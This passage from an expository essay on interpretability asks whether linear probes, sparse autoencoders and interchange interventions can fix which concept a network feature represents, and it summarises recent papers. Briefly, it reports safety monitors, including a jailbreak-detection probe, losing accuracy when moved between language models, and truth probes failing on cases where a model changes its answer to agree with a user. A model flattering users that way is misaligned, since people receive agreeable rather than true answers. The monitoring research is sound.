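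Real images are messier than these, and a few labelled images of empty crossings would rule out B and C. But an engineer has to think of the confusion with stripes before collecting those images, and many others are possible in a network with thousands of activations.

### Random networks can pass too

The linear representation hypothesis is that trained networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. A successful linear probe is the standard evidence for it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that this evidence is too easy to get.

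A known result about random features implies that a probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Random features are fixed functions of the input with randomly chosen parameters. If a factor depends smoothly enough on the input, as a person's position in an image might, then with enough random features there is almost certainly a linear readout that recovers it to any desired accuracy. Strictly, the factor has to belong to the class of functions that the features can approximate in the limit.

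In their simulation, this happens at modest sizes. Two hidden numbers between −1 and 1 pass through 256 random cosine functions and then a small two-layer network. In one version, the network keeps its random initial weights, and in the other, training makes the two numbers linearly readable. Once the network is about 100 units wide, linear probes recover both numbers almost perfectly in either version.

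The two versions do have different geometry. In the trained network with strong weight decay, the activations lie almost on a flat plane whose two axes are the hidden numbers. In the random network, they lie on a curved surface that bends in directions the probe ignores. Kutluozen and colleagues call the flat case a linear world model and define it by

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x)

where z(x) contains the true factors, rescaled to be uncorrelated with unit variance, and ε(x) is a remainder that is uncorrelated with them and has little variance compared with Wz(x). They propose three diagnostics:

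- Reverse predictivity runs the probe backwards. It measures how much of the variance in the activations a linear function of the factors can explain. At a width of 1,024, the figure was 0.99 for the trained network with weight decay, 0.78 for one trained without it and about 0.2 for the random network.
- Spectral concentration looks at the directions in which the activations vary most, and measures how far these are linear functions of the factors.
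- The transfer test trains a probe on images in one visual style and applies it to scenes with the same layout in another style.

They then tested real vision models on artificial scenes with four people and two animals, drawn in two styles, where the exact position of every figure is known. The table below shows the average results for DINOv3, a model that Meta trained on images without labels. R² is the share of variance explained. The position correlations use the average over image patches, while the other rows use the model's summary vector for the whole image.

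| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Positions from activations (R²) | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Activations from positions (R²) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| The same, for the 32 leading directions | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The first row greatly exaggerates the benefit of training, because a better-tuned probe doubles the random network's score to 0.66. Pretraining clearly adds structure, but DINOv3 is still far from a linear world model. In larger versions of DINOv3, positions are easier to decode but account for a smaller share of the variance. On photographs of celebrities, pretrained models reached about a third of the highest reverse predictivity their activations allowed, compared with a tenth or less for random models. But on two of three standard benchmarks of simple shapes,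 the pretrained models had lower reverse predictivity than random ones, so this diagnostic needs careful interpretation.

A safety engineer might reasonably not care whether `pedestrian` explains much of a network's variance, because pedestrians take up few pixels and a network could encode them perfectly in a direction along which activations hardly vary. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that two of their diagnostics underrate such concepts. The transfer test is closer to what a specification needs, because it checks whether the same readout works on different images. The probe transferred only partly. Even with its output rescaled to suit the new style, it explained 16% of the variation in position when transferred one way and 31% the other way.

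If random features are rich enough for a probe to read out `pedestrian`, they are probably also rich enough for one to read out "pedestrian who explains the stop" or "upright shape near a crossing". A probe for each predicate would score well against its own labels. High accuracy would then reflect the labels the engineer supplied, and wouldn't show that the network represents one of these predicates rather than another.

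How far this applies to current networks is an empirical question, and probes on random features predict some concepts poorly. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, to separate true from false statements about animals. When the model had random weights, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained weights, all four probes reached 1.0, so they detect something the model acquired in training.

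### Moving a probe to another network

If two networks share a concept, a probe for it should carry over from one to the other. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) work out what the networks must have in common for this to happen.

The theorem applies to two networks that have final layers of the same size and give identical output scores on every input. Under mild conditions, each network's final activations are an invertible affine transformation of the other's, h′ = Ah + b. Any linear probe on the first network then has a counterpart on the second that gives every input the same score. But the outputs determine the final activations only up to such a transformation, which is why rescaling h₂ changed the favoured probe without changing the network's outputs. The theorem covers only the final layer, and earlier layers may differ in more complicated ways.

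Probes can transfer between two networks that behave differently and share only part of their representational structure. For a given set of probes, two activation vectors are equivalent if every probe gives them the same score. Lee and Kondor call the space of these equivalence classes the probe-visible quotient. If the probes on both networks compute the same family of functions of the input, the two quotients match exactly, however different the full activations are.

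They tested the idea by moving safety monitors from Alibaba's language model Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, aligning the two quotients using only unlabelled text. After the move, the sentiment probe's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.975 to 0.972, and the toxicity probe's fell from 0.976 to 0.926. The AUROC of the probe for jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, fell from 0.974 to 0.669.

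Successful transfer is useful, but it can't confirm that a probe detects the predicate it is named after. The theorem assumes that the two sets of probes already compute the same functions, and it applies whether or not those functions are the intended ones. If probe B, which responds mostly to crossings, transferred perfectly, it would miss the same person on the road in both networks.

Lee and Kondor also show why a failed probe doesn't prove that a concept is absent. If a concept depends on whether two binary features agree, a linear probe can do no better than chance, but a probe that also uses products of activations detected it every time. The choice of probe family therefore affects which predicates a researcher can find.

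### Information, use and error

Philosophers generally require more than decodability before they say that activations represent a property. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns each of three widely accepted conditions for representation into a test.

First, the activations must carry information about the property, which a probe can establish directly. If half the images contain a pedestrian, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether any given image does. If a probe predicts this from the activations with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about it.

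However, the information in a network's activations doesn't determine which predicate the network represents. Activations carry exactly as much information about `pedestrian` as about its negation, and nearly as much about anything closely correlated with it. Information alone also can't explain how a representation can be wrong. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone wearing prism glasses, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. That person's internal states carry just as much information about the object's position as anyone else's.

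Harding's second condition is use, meaning that the system relies on the information to do its task. The test is to change the activations so that they carry less information about the property, then see whether performance drops. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the property, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe for it less certain. The change must also leave the outputs of probes for all other properties the same.

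This is a good definition, but it inherits the problem in the table of probes. If `pedestrian` and `crossing` have the same labels on every available image, then the successful probes for one are also the successful probes for the other. No change can make these probes less certain and leave their outputs alone, so the test can't be run until someone finds images that separate the two properties. Harding expects no single probe to capture how later layers decode a property, and leaves open which probes count as plausible. (Causal tests that don't depend on probes are a separate matter.)

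The third condition is that the activations can misrepresent the property. One of Harding's examples is a language model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, shifting the activations towards "noun" should correct the answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the reverse test, which inserts information from an input that has the property and checks whether the model then treats another input as having it.

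*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this condition out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success or failure. The condition seems worth keeping for safety predicates, because applying it requires choosing what counts as an error, and that choice is easy to miss when only accuracy is measured. Suppose a probe's output is positive for people and for shop mannequins. The network might represent `pedestrian` and be wrong about mannequins, or it might represent "human-shaped object" and be right about them. Harding's test is whether correcting the activations improves the output, which depends on what counts as a good output. If the correct action in the driving labels is to stop for mannequins, no correction will help. The standard of error then comes from the task and can't be determined from the activations.

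### Readings that have to fit together

Logic also provides a test that needs no labels, because the rules for negation and conjunction limit which readings are consistent with each other. If a probe classifies both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, no classical interpretation matches its readings.

Probes usually output probabilities, which must satisfy

- p(¬A) = 1 − p(A)
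- p(A) + p(B) − 1 ≤ p(A ∧ B) ≤ the smaller of p(A) and p(B)

If p(A) = 0.9 and p(B) = 0.8, then p(A ∧ B) must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. A reading of 0.75 fits, because we can assign 0.75 to "both", 0.15 to "only A", 0.05 to "only B" and 0.05 to "neither". A reading of 0.85 doesn't, since "both" can't be more probable than B. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) derives similar exact conditions for conditional statements, using a third truth value for statements that are neither true nor false.

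Such checks cover only two statements at a time, so readings can pass all of them and still be inconsistent. Suppose A, B and C each have probability 0.5 and every conjunction of two of them has probability 0. Each pair is consistent, but the three statements would be mutually exclusive with a total probability of 1.5, which is impossible because the total can't exceed 1.

The test is informative only if an engineer measures the compound statement separately. If they instead compute `pedestrian ∧ red_light` from two probes by the rules of probability, the result will be coherent whatever the probes detect. Separate measurement is easy in language models, because a negation or conjunction is another sentence that the model can take as input. This is one reason the predicate `true(x)`, with sentences as its domain, has become the main test case.

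Even there, negation alone is a weak test, because a probe that classifies every true sentence as false and every false one as true passes it perfectly. A conjunction test rules out this probe. If A is true and B is false, the probe classifies A as false but "A and B" as true, which is inconsistent.

Even perfect coherence shows only that at least one interpretation fits. If we swap the extensions of `pedestrian` and `red_light`, every compound reading still follows the rules. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) similarly argues that coherence can't single out truth, because too many other properties of sentences are also coherent, including being true in some other possible world.

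Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for an internal state that works like a belief, all of which come in degrees. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent across negations, conjunctions and rephrasings. It should be uniform, so that one decoding method works for cities, numbers and job applicants alike. And the model should use it to choose its output. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because test sets need uncontroversial facts, and on those facts "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online". They describe uniformity as a pragmatic standard, meant to let people decode beliefs in areas where they have no labels. Someone applying a safety predicate to new scenes is in the same position.

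### What truth probes detect

A probe's high accuracy on one dataset may not carry over to other kinds of sentences. The dataset for an early truth probe contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

Poulis and colleagues examined this failure across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on the first kind but had an AUROC of about 0 on the second, which means they scored the false sentence above the true one in almost every pair. A probe that detected whether the city and country match would behave this way. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both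 kinds of sentence.

Probes generalize better to negated statements in more capable models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but beat chance on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a low bar, but the trend is encouraging. It also appears in what models write. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the most capable models contradict themselves much less when the same question is framed differently. But frontier models are still not fully coherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) measured how well seven of them follow the law of total probability and found a 4.5-fold spread. Persistent incoherence on a question was also a sign that the answer was wrong.

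Some probes that seem to detect truth may be responding to wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers given only the words of a sentence, not the network's activations. The probes are much more accurate on most datasets. When trained on sentences about cities and tested on negated Spanish–English translations, they are 96% and 99% accurate on two sizes of Llama-2, while the wording classifier is at chance. But when trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the wording classifier gets every sentence wrong, and the probes are only 7% accurate on the smaller model and 55% on the larger one.

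Other changes to the input break probes even in models that handle negation. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence made the best direction for truth almost perpendicular to the best direction without the question. A probe trained on statements that count two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements that count more than five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so truth was still readable there. The models had up to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent truth more uniformly.

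*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the clearest parallel to the pedestrian at the crossing, using truth probes trained only on contexts where the model complies with its instructions. In that data, "this is true" and "this is the prescribed answer" can't be told apart, so a probe can fail in a new context even though the truth can still be read linearly from the activations.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's data, but were close to chance, at an AUROC of about 0.55, on cases where the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data together worked on every type, so the earlier failures didn't mean that a general direction was missing.

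But there was more than one such direction. Ying and colleagues removed the direction they had found from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each had high accuracy on every kind of truth. They then pushed the model's activations along different directions to see which affected its answers. Pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the general direction does best on uniformity and the specific ones do best on use.

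## Do features found without labels supply a unique vocabulary?

A probe can find only the concepts that somebody has labelled. Researchers can also split a network's activations into features without using labels, and name the features afterwards. If every attempt produced the same features, the network would have a unique vocabulary, and interpreting a specification would mean translating its predicates into that vocabulary.

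### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. For a vector of activations h,

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

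The first line is the encoder. It turns h into a long list of numbers called latents, and the function σ makes most of them zero and none of them negative. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. These columns are the dictionary. In the original version, training adjusts the weights to minimise

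‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises latent activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few latents for each input. Researchers keep every dictionary direction at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. TopK, a popular newer version, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

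The dictionary usually has many more latents than the network has activations, on the reasoning that a network can encode more features than activations if their directions overlap.

Each latent's extension is the set of inputs on which it is above zero, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that many researchers hope to use such latents to list every feature in a model, which might let them check safety properties such as "a model will never lie". This hope seems to presuppose that a network has one objective decomposition into features, and Paulo and Belrose tested whether it does.

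### Same data, different features

They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so an algorithm paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

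Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even these figures may be too high for anyone who wants matching extensions, because a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

Training more autoencoders slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent it was matched with in another dictionary, at a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had only the second dictionary could easily have missed the country-name concept.

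The amount of agreement also depends on how the autoencoder is built. Paulo and Belrose found that the original version, with the activity penalty, was more stable than TopK. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on large weights to TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M. This raised the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But most latents died. At one setting, 1,699 survived, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. People who used the same stable training method would get similar features, but another stable method might produce different ones.

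### Regions that reappear

When a feature fails to reappear, a second autoencoder may have described the same part of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that this often happens. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated each latent's probability of reappearing in another run. The average probability was about 0.75. Around 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and around 10% in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ.

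Gerasimov and colleagues also found that deleting unstable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than deleting stable ones, even though they deleted four times as many unstable latents because those are less active. The unstable latents tended to respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words.

However, their directions lay in much the same part of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by building artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, whatever the seed. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was in roughly the same place in each dictionary.

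A region of activation space may be determinate even if the features in it are not. Suppose a driving network encodes pedestrians and cyclists in a single plane of that space. The same images might produce strong activity there under every autoencoder, which would roughly fix the extension of "pedestrian or cyclist". This would be enough for a rule about stopping for either, but not for a rule about who may use the cycle lane.

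In GPT-2, though, the region was large. Measured by effective rank, the unstable directions filled about 60% of the dimensions of the activation space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Knowing that a feature lies somewhere in that region therefore doesn't narrow it down much. Dismissing unstable features on the grounds that they carry little of the signal is also risky. Gerasimov and colleagues measured average effects on ordinary text, and unstable latents were active on only 0.18% of tokens (words or pieces of words). Children on motorways are also rare, so a driving network could lose its feature for them with hardly any effect on its average performance.

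### Missing, merged and absorbed features

The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members can't be divided further. They tested completeness by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while a dictionary with 768 had no similar latent. Larger dictionaries kept adding such latents.

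But larger dictionaries also merged features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to decompose the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The decomposition was far from complete, explaining only 55% of the variance in the directions.

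The four driving scenes illustrate how the activity penalty encourages this merging. Suppose a network encodes a pedestrian and a red light as two perpendicular directions of length 1. In scene d, which has both, a dictionary with one latent for each concept incurs a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A larger dictionary can add a direction halfway between the two and reconstruct the same activations using a single latent with activation √2, or about 1.41. The penalty then favours one latent for "pedestrian only", one for "red light only" and one for "both". An engineer who named the first latent `pedestrian` would miss the person in scene d, where only the "both" latent is active.

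A similar problem, called feature absorption, occurs in real language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S, which can fail to respond to "short" because a latent for that particular word responds instead. People usually interpret a latent by looking at inputs that activate it, which won't reveal the words it misses.

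### One dictionary, two readings

Two autoencoders can have identical dictionaries and still disagree about which latents are active. Take a dictionary of three directions in a plane, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), and allow two active latents at a time. Then

(0.6, 1.8) = 0.6a + 1.8b = b + c

Each sum is exact and uses two latents. If a is called `pedestrian`, the predicate is true of this input under the first reading and false under the second.

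*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition that rules this out. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, any exact representation with at most k active latents is unique. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the spark in the example is 3, which guarantees uniqueness for one active latent but not for two.

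Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that the ambiguity is unavoidable for some dictionaries, because every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations just as well but activates different latents on some inputs. They also compared training runs of TopK autoencoders with 40 active latents. On Pythia-160M, matched directions from two runs had an average cosine of 0.81. For a typical input, however, the latents active in both runs made up only 40% of those active in either, so about 23 of the 40 agreed. On DINOv2, a vision model, the figures were 0.84 and 52%. Comparing dictionaries therefore overstates how far two runs agree on extensions.

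Nelson and colleagues also prove that two runs must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the active latents if the reconstruction error is small, the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations and values, and the directions active on any two inputs are close enough to perpendicular. Their most elaborate design raised the overlap of active latents to 99.7% on artificial data. On Pythia-160M the overlap was 37.5%, slightly below the ordinary version's, which they attribute to the difficulty of training the elaborate design.

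### What the identifiability theorems guarantee

Agreement between runs doesn't establish that the features are the right ones. Researchers address this with identifiability theorems, which assume that the data come from hidden factors, such as the positions of people and the colour of the light, and show how closely a method can recover them. If a method recovers the factors up to a linear map, each recovered number may be a weighted mixture of several factors. Recovery up to permutation and rescaling is much stronger, because each recovered number is a single factor multiplied by a constant, and only the order of the factors and the constants are unknown.

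*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves results of both kinds for networks that learn to classify. It assumes that the input determines the factors, that the log-odds between labels are linear in the factors, and that training finds the best possible solution. Suppose the network's final layer has at least as many activations as there are independent combinations of factors that affect the labels. Then the part of those activations that the output depends on is a linear function of the factors. With fewer activations, the best solution is generally nonlinear.

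This guarantee can be weak. If the only labels are `stop` and `go`, n′ can't exceed 1. If a pedestrian and a red light each raise the odds of `stop`, the theorem then guarantees only a weighted sum of the two.

Zhou and Klindt describe two ways to get from a linear map to individual factors. One applies when the label comes first, as when someone decides to write a 7 and then draws it. In that case, each neuron encodes one factor if there are exactly as many activations as factors, activations can't be negative, and training favours small activations. The proof also assumes that the factors are non-negative and have a particular distribution for each label.

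The other way applies when the factors come first and someone labels the result, as with photographs. If at most k factors are present at once, and the matrix that combines them for the labels has a spark greater than 2k, the activations contain enough information to recover every factor. The stop-or-go example fails this condition even for k = 1, because you can't tell from a single weighted sum which of its two terms was present. Even when the condition holds, a method still has to learn the matrix. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, recovery was almost perfect with supervision. Without it, the correlation between the recovered and true factors was about 0.86 when one factor was present at a time, and lower when more were.

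In their simulations, moderate violations of several assumptions did little harm, but allowing negative factors badly damaged the one-factor-per-neuron result. When a van hides a child, a street image also violates the assumption that the input determines the factors. Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap is whether a true sparse process generates real data at all, which they call "perhaps a philosophical question". If there is no such process, the theorems still hold, but there are no true factors for a dictionary to match.

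Another approach compares pairs of inputs. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder on the difference between two activation vectors. Two sentences may each involve many concepts but differ in only a few, so the difference is easier to separate into concepts. Joshi and colleagues assume that activations are a linear function of the concepts and that no information about the changing concepts is lost. If the changes are also varied enough, the autoencoder recovers them up to a linear map. Joshi and colleagues then add a sparsity limit and assume that no two concepts always change together and that concepts change by continuously varying amounts. With these additions, the autoencoder recovers the changes up to permutation and rescaling.

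A predicate such as `pedestrian` violates the last assumption because it is either true or false. This matters at a crossing with signals, where people mostly walk while the cars have a red light. Suppose the pedestrian and the light both change in 60% of the image pairs and only one of them changes in the other 40%. With one latent per concept, an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 latents are active per pair. An autoencoder could instead use one latent for the sum of the two changes and another for their difference. Only one of these latents is active when both concepts change, and both are active when a single concept changes, so the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. The mixed latents therefore satisfy the sparsity limit more easily than the intended ones.

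For language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove that learning to predict the next token leads to a linear relation of a different sort. They assume that text comes from discrete hidden concepts. A model's final activations are then approximately

A · (log p₁, log p₂, …) + b

where each p is the probability, given the text so far, of one combination of concept values. This helps to explain why linear probes work so well. The approximation requires the text to leave little doubt about which concepts produced it, along with some conditions on how the probabilities vary between tokens.

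However, the list has an entry for every combination of concepts, so its length doubles with each added yes-or-no concept. A model has only thousands of activations per layer, so A has to compress the list, and nobody can simply invert A to recover the concepts. Liu and colleagues suggest judging sparse autoencoders by how close they come to supervised probes, which again requires labels.

### A test on known concepts

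In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on 382,459 sentences they had generated with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They controlled how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together, and trained the probes and autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

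Probes identified the concepts considerably better than autoencoders until the correlation between concepts exceeded 0.9. Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. An engineer who equated a predicate with its best latent would therefore capture only part of the predicate's extension.

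Mueller and colleagues also increased the latent most closely correlated with each concept, then divided the change in that concept by the total change in unrelated ones. With weakly correlated concepts on Pythia-70M, the average ratio was 0.84 for TopK autoencoders and 0.29 for the original type. For the original type, the unrelated changes together were therefore more than three times the intended change. Sparse shift autoencoders also scored 0.29, despite their theorem. The sentences came from a simple artificial grammar with four concepts, which should have made the task easier than on real text. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods may be more reliable for work on specific concepts, and they advise treating an autoencoder's features as one valid approximate decomposition.

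### A dictionary still needs names

Even if these problems were solved and an autoencoder recovered every true feature up to permutation and rescaling, the theorems wouldn't determine which latent to call `pedestrian` and which to call `red_light`, because a permutation can swap the two. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, there are 16,384 × 16,383, or about 268 million, ways to assign the two names to different latents. The rescaling in Joshi and colleagues' result can also be negative, so even a latent that tracks pedestrians might not distinguish someone arriving from someone leaving.

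A unique dictionary would still help a great deal, because it is a finite list, whereas a probe can point in infinitely many directions. If 64 latents are active on each image and one of them is the feature for pedestrians, a single image labeled "pedestrian" reduces the candidates from all 16,384 latents to 64. Each further label eliminates the latents whose activity doesn't match it, and a modest number of labels might leave only one. If splitting or absorption has divided the concept among several latents, the engineer has to search combinations of latents, which are far more numerous.

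Researchers often name a latent by having a language model describe examples that activate it. These descriptions help find candidates, but they can be convincing even when there is little to describe. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared across seeds, yet automatic descriptions could still score highly. Descriptions of real features also depend on the examples used, so they can fail to distinguish pedestrians from crossings, just as a probe can.

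## Do interventions on a network settle which predicate a feature realises?

Probes and dictionaries show which inputs a feature responds to, but a network may encode pedestrians in some direction and never use that direction to drive. Researchers can test whether the network uses it by changing the activations and observing the output. The main framework for such tests is causal abstraction, in which researchers check whether interventions on a network match interventions on a simpler algorithm. The result depends heavily on how freely they may choose the mapping between the two.

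### Swapping part of a scene

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the basic test with a two-neuron network that computes "and". If we change one number, their network computes the driving rule instead. Let p be 1 if there is a pedestrian and 0 if not, and let r be the same for a red light. The two activations are

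h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34r

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94r

and the car stops if h₁ + h₂ is above 0.3.

| Scene | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: empty road, green light | 0 | 0 | 0 | go |
| b: empty road, red light | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | stop |
| c: someone crossing, green light | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | stop |
| d: someone crossing, red light | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | stop |

The algorithm has two variables, `pedestrian` and `red_light`, and outputs `stop` if either is true. Suppose someone claims that h₁ holds `pedestrian`. An interchange intervention tests the claim with two inputs, called the source and the base:

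1. Run the source, say scene a, and record h₁ = 0.
2. Run the base, say scene c, but replace its h₁ with the recorded value.
3. Run the algorithm on scene c with the value of `pedestrian` from scene a, and compare the outputs.

In the algorithm, both variables are now false, so the output is `go`. In the network, h₁ + h₂ is 0 + 0.34, which is above 0.3, so the car stops and the claim fails for this pair. Interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree, is 15 out of 16, or 94%.

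The error arises because each neuron holds a mixture of the two concepts. Rotating the plane by 20 degrees gives the coordinates y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂, which equal p and r. Swapping y₁ and then rotating back gives an accuracy of 100%. The rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function that locates an algorithm's variables in the activations.

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues learn it with a method called distributed alignment search. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable, then freezes the network's weights. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

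This test can detect the exchange of pedestrians and red lights that no axiom could exclude. If we look for `pedestrian` in y₂, the network's output matches the algorithm's for only 10 of the 16 pairs. For example, inserting y₂ from scene b into scene a makes the car stop, although neither scene has a pedestrian. But we can calculate the algorithm's output only if someone has already labelled which scenes contain pedestrians. An engineer who had labelled red lights as pedestrians would get 100% agreement for y₂. The interventions therefore locate a concept that somebody has already labelled. If people and crossings always appear together, every swap gives the same result whichever of the two we look for.

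A perfect score can also be misleading about what the network stores. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on pairs of sentences such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". Their algorithm had a variable for whether one word implies the other, and they located it in the network's activations with 100% accuracy. When they split that part of the activations further, they found that it consisted almost entirely of separate representations of the two words. Swapping it between inputs had moved both words at once, which had the same effect as moving the relation between them.

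### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
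- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. The theorem covers interventions that insert values produced by actual inputs, including several such interventions in a row.

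An example with four scenes and a layer of three neurons shows why. The scenes are numbered from 1 to 4, and the alignment map sends the activations for scene a to (1, 1, 1), those for scene b to (2, 2, 2), and so on. The first position is for `pedestrian`, the second is for `red_light`, and the third is spare. Each position holds the scene's number, which determines the value of every variable.

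Now put the `pedestrian` value from scene a into scene c. The result is (1, 3, 3), which no scene produces. We haven't yet decided which activations the map pairs with (1, 3, 3), so we can pick any unused ones that make the car go, because `go` is the algorithm's output. We then do the same for every other mixture. The mixtures can be numbered, but the activations that produce a given output are too numerous for that, so we never run out. (This step treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision.)

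The finished map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. Its construction does not require `pedestrian` to be true of the right scenes. Each of the 27 pairs of extensions that fit the driving rule defines an algorithm that makes correct decisions, so if the network meets the assumptions, all 27 pass the test perfectly.

### Algorithms in untrained networks

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from data. They used neural networks that are flexible but always invertible, and compared them with rotations.

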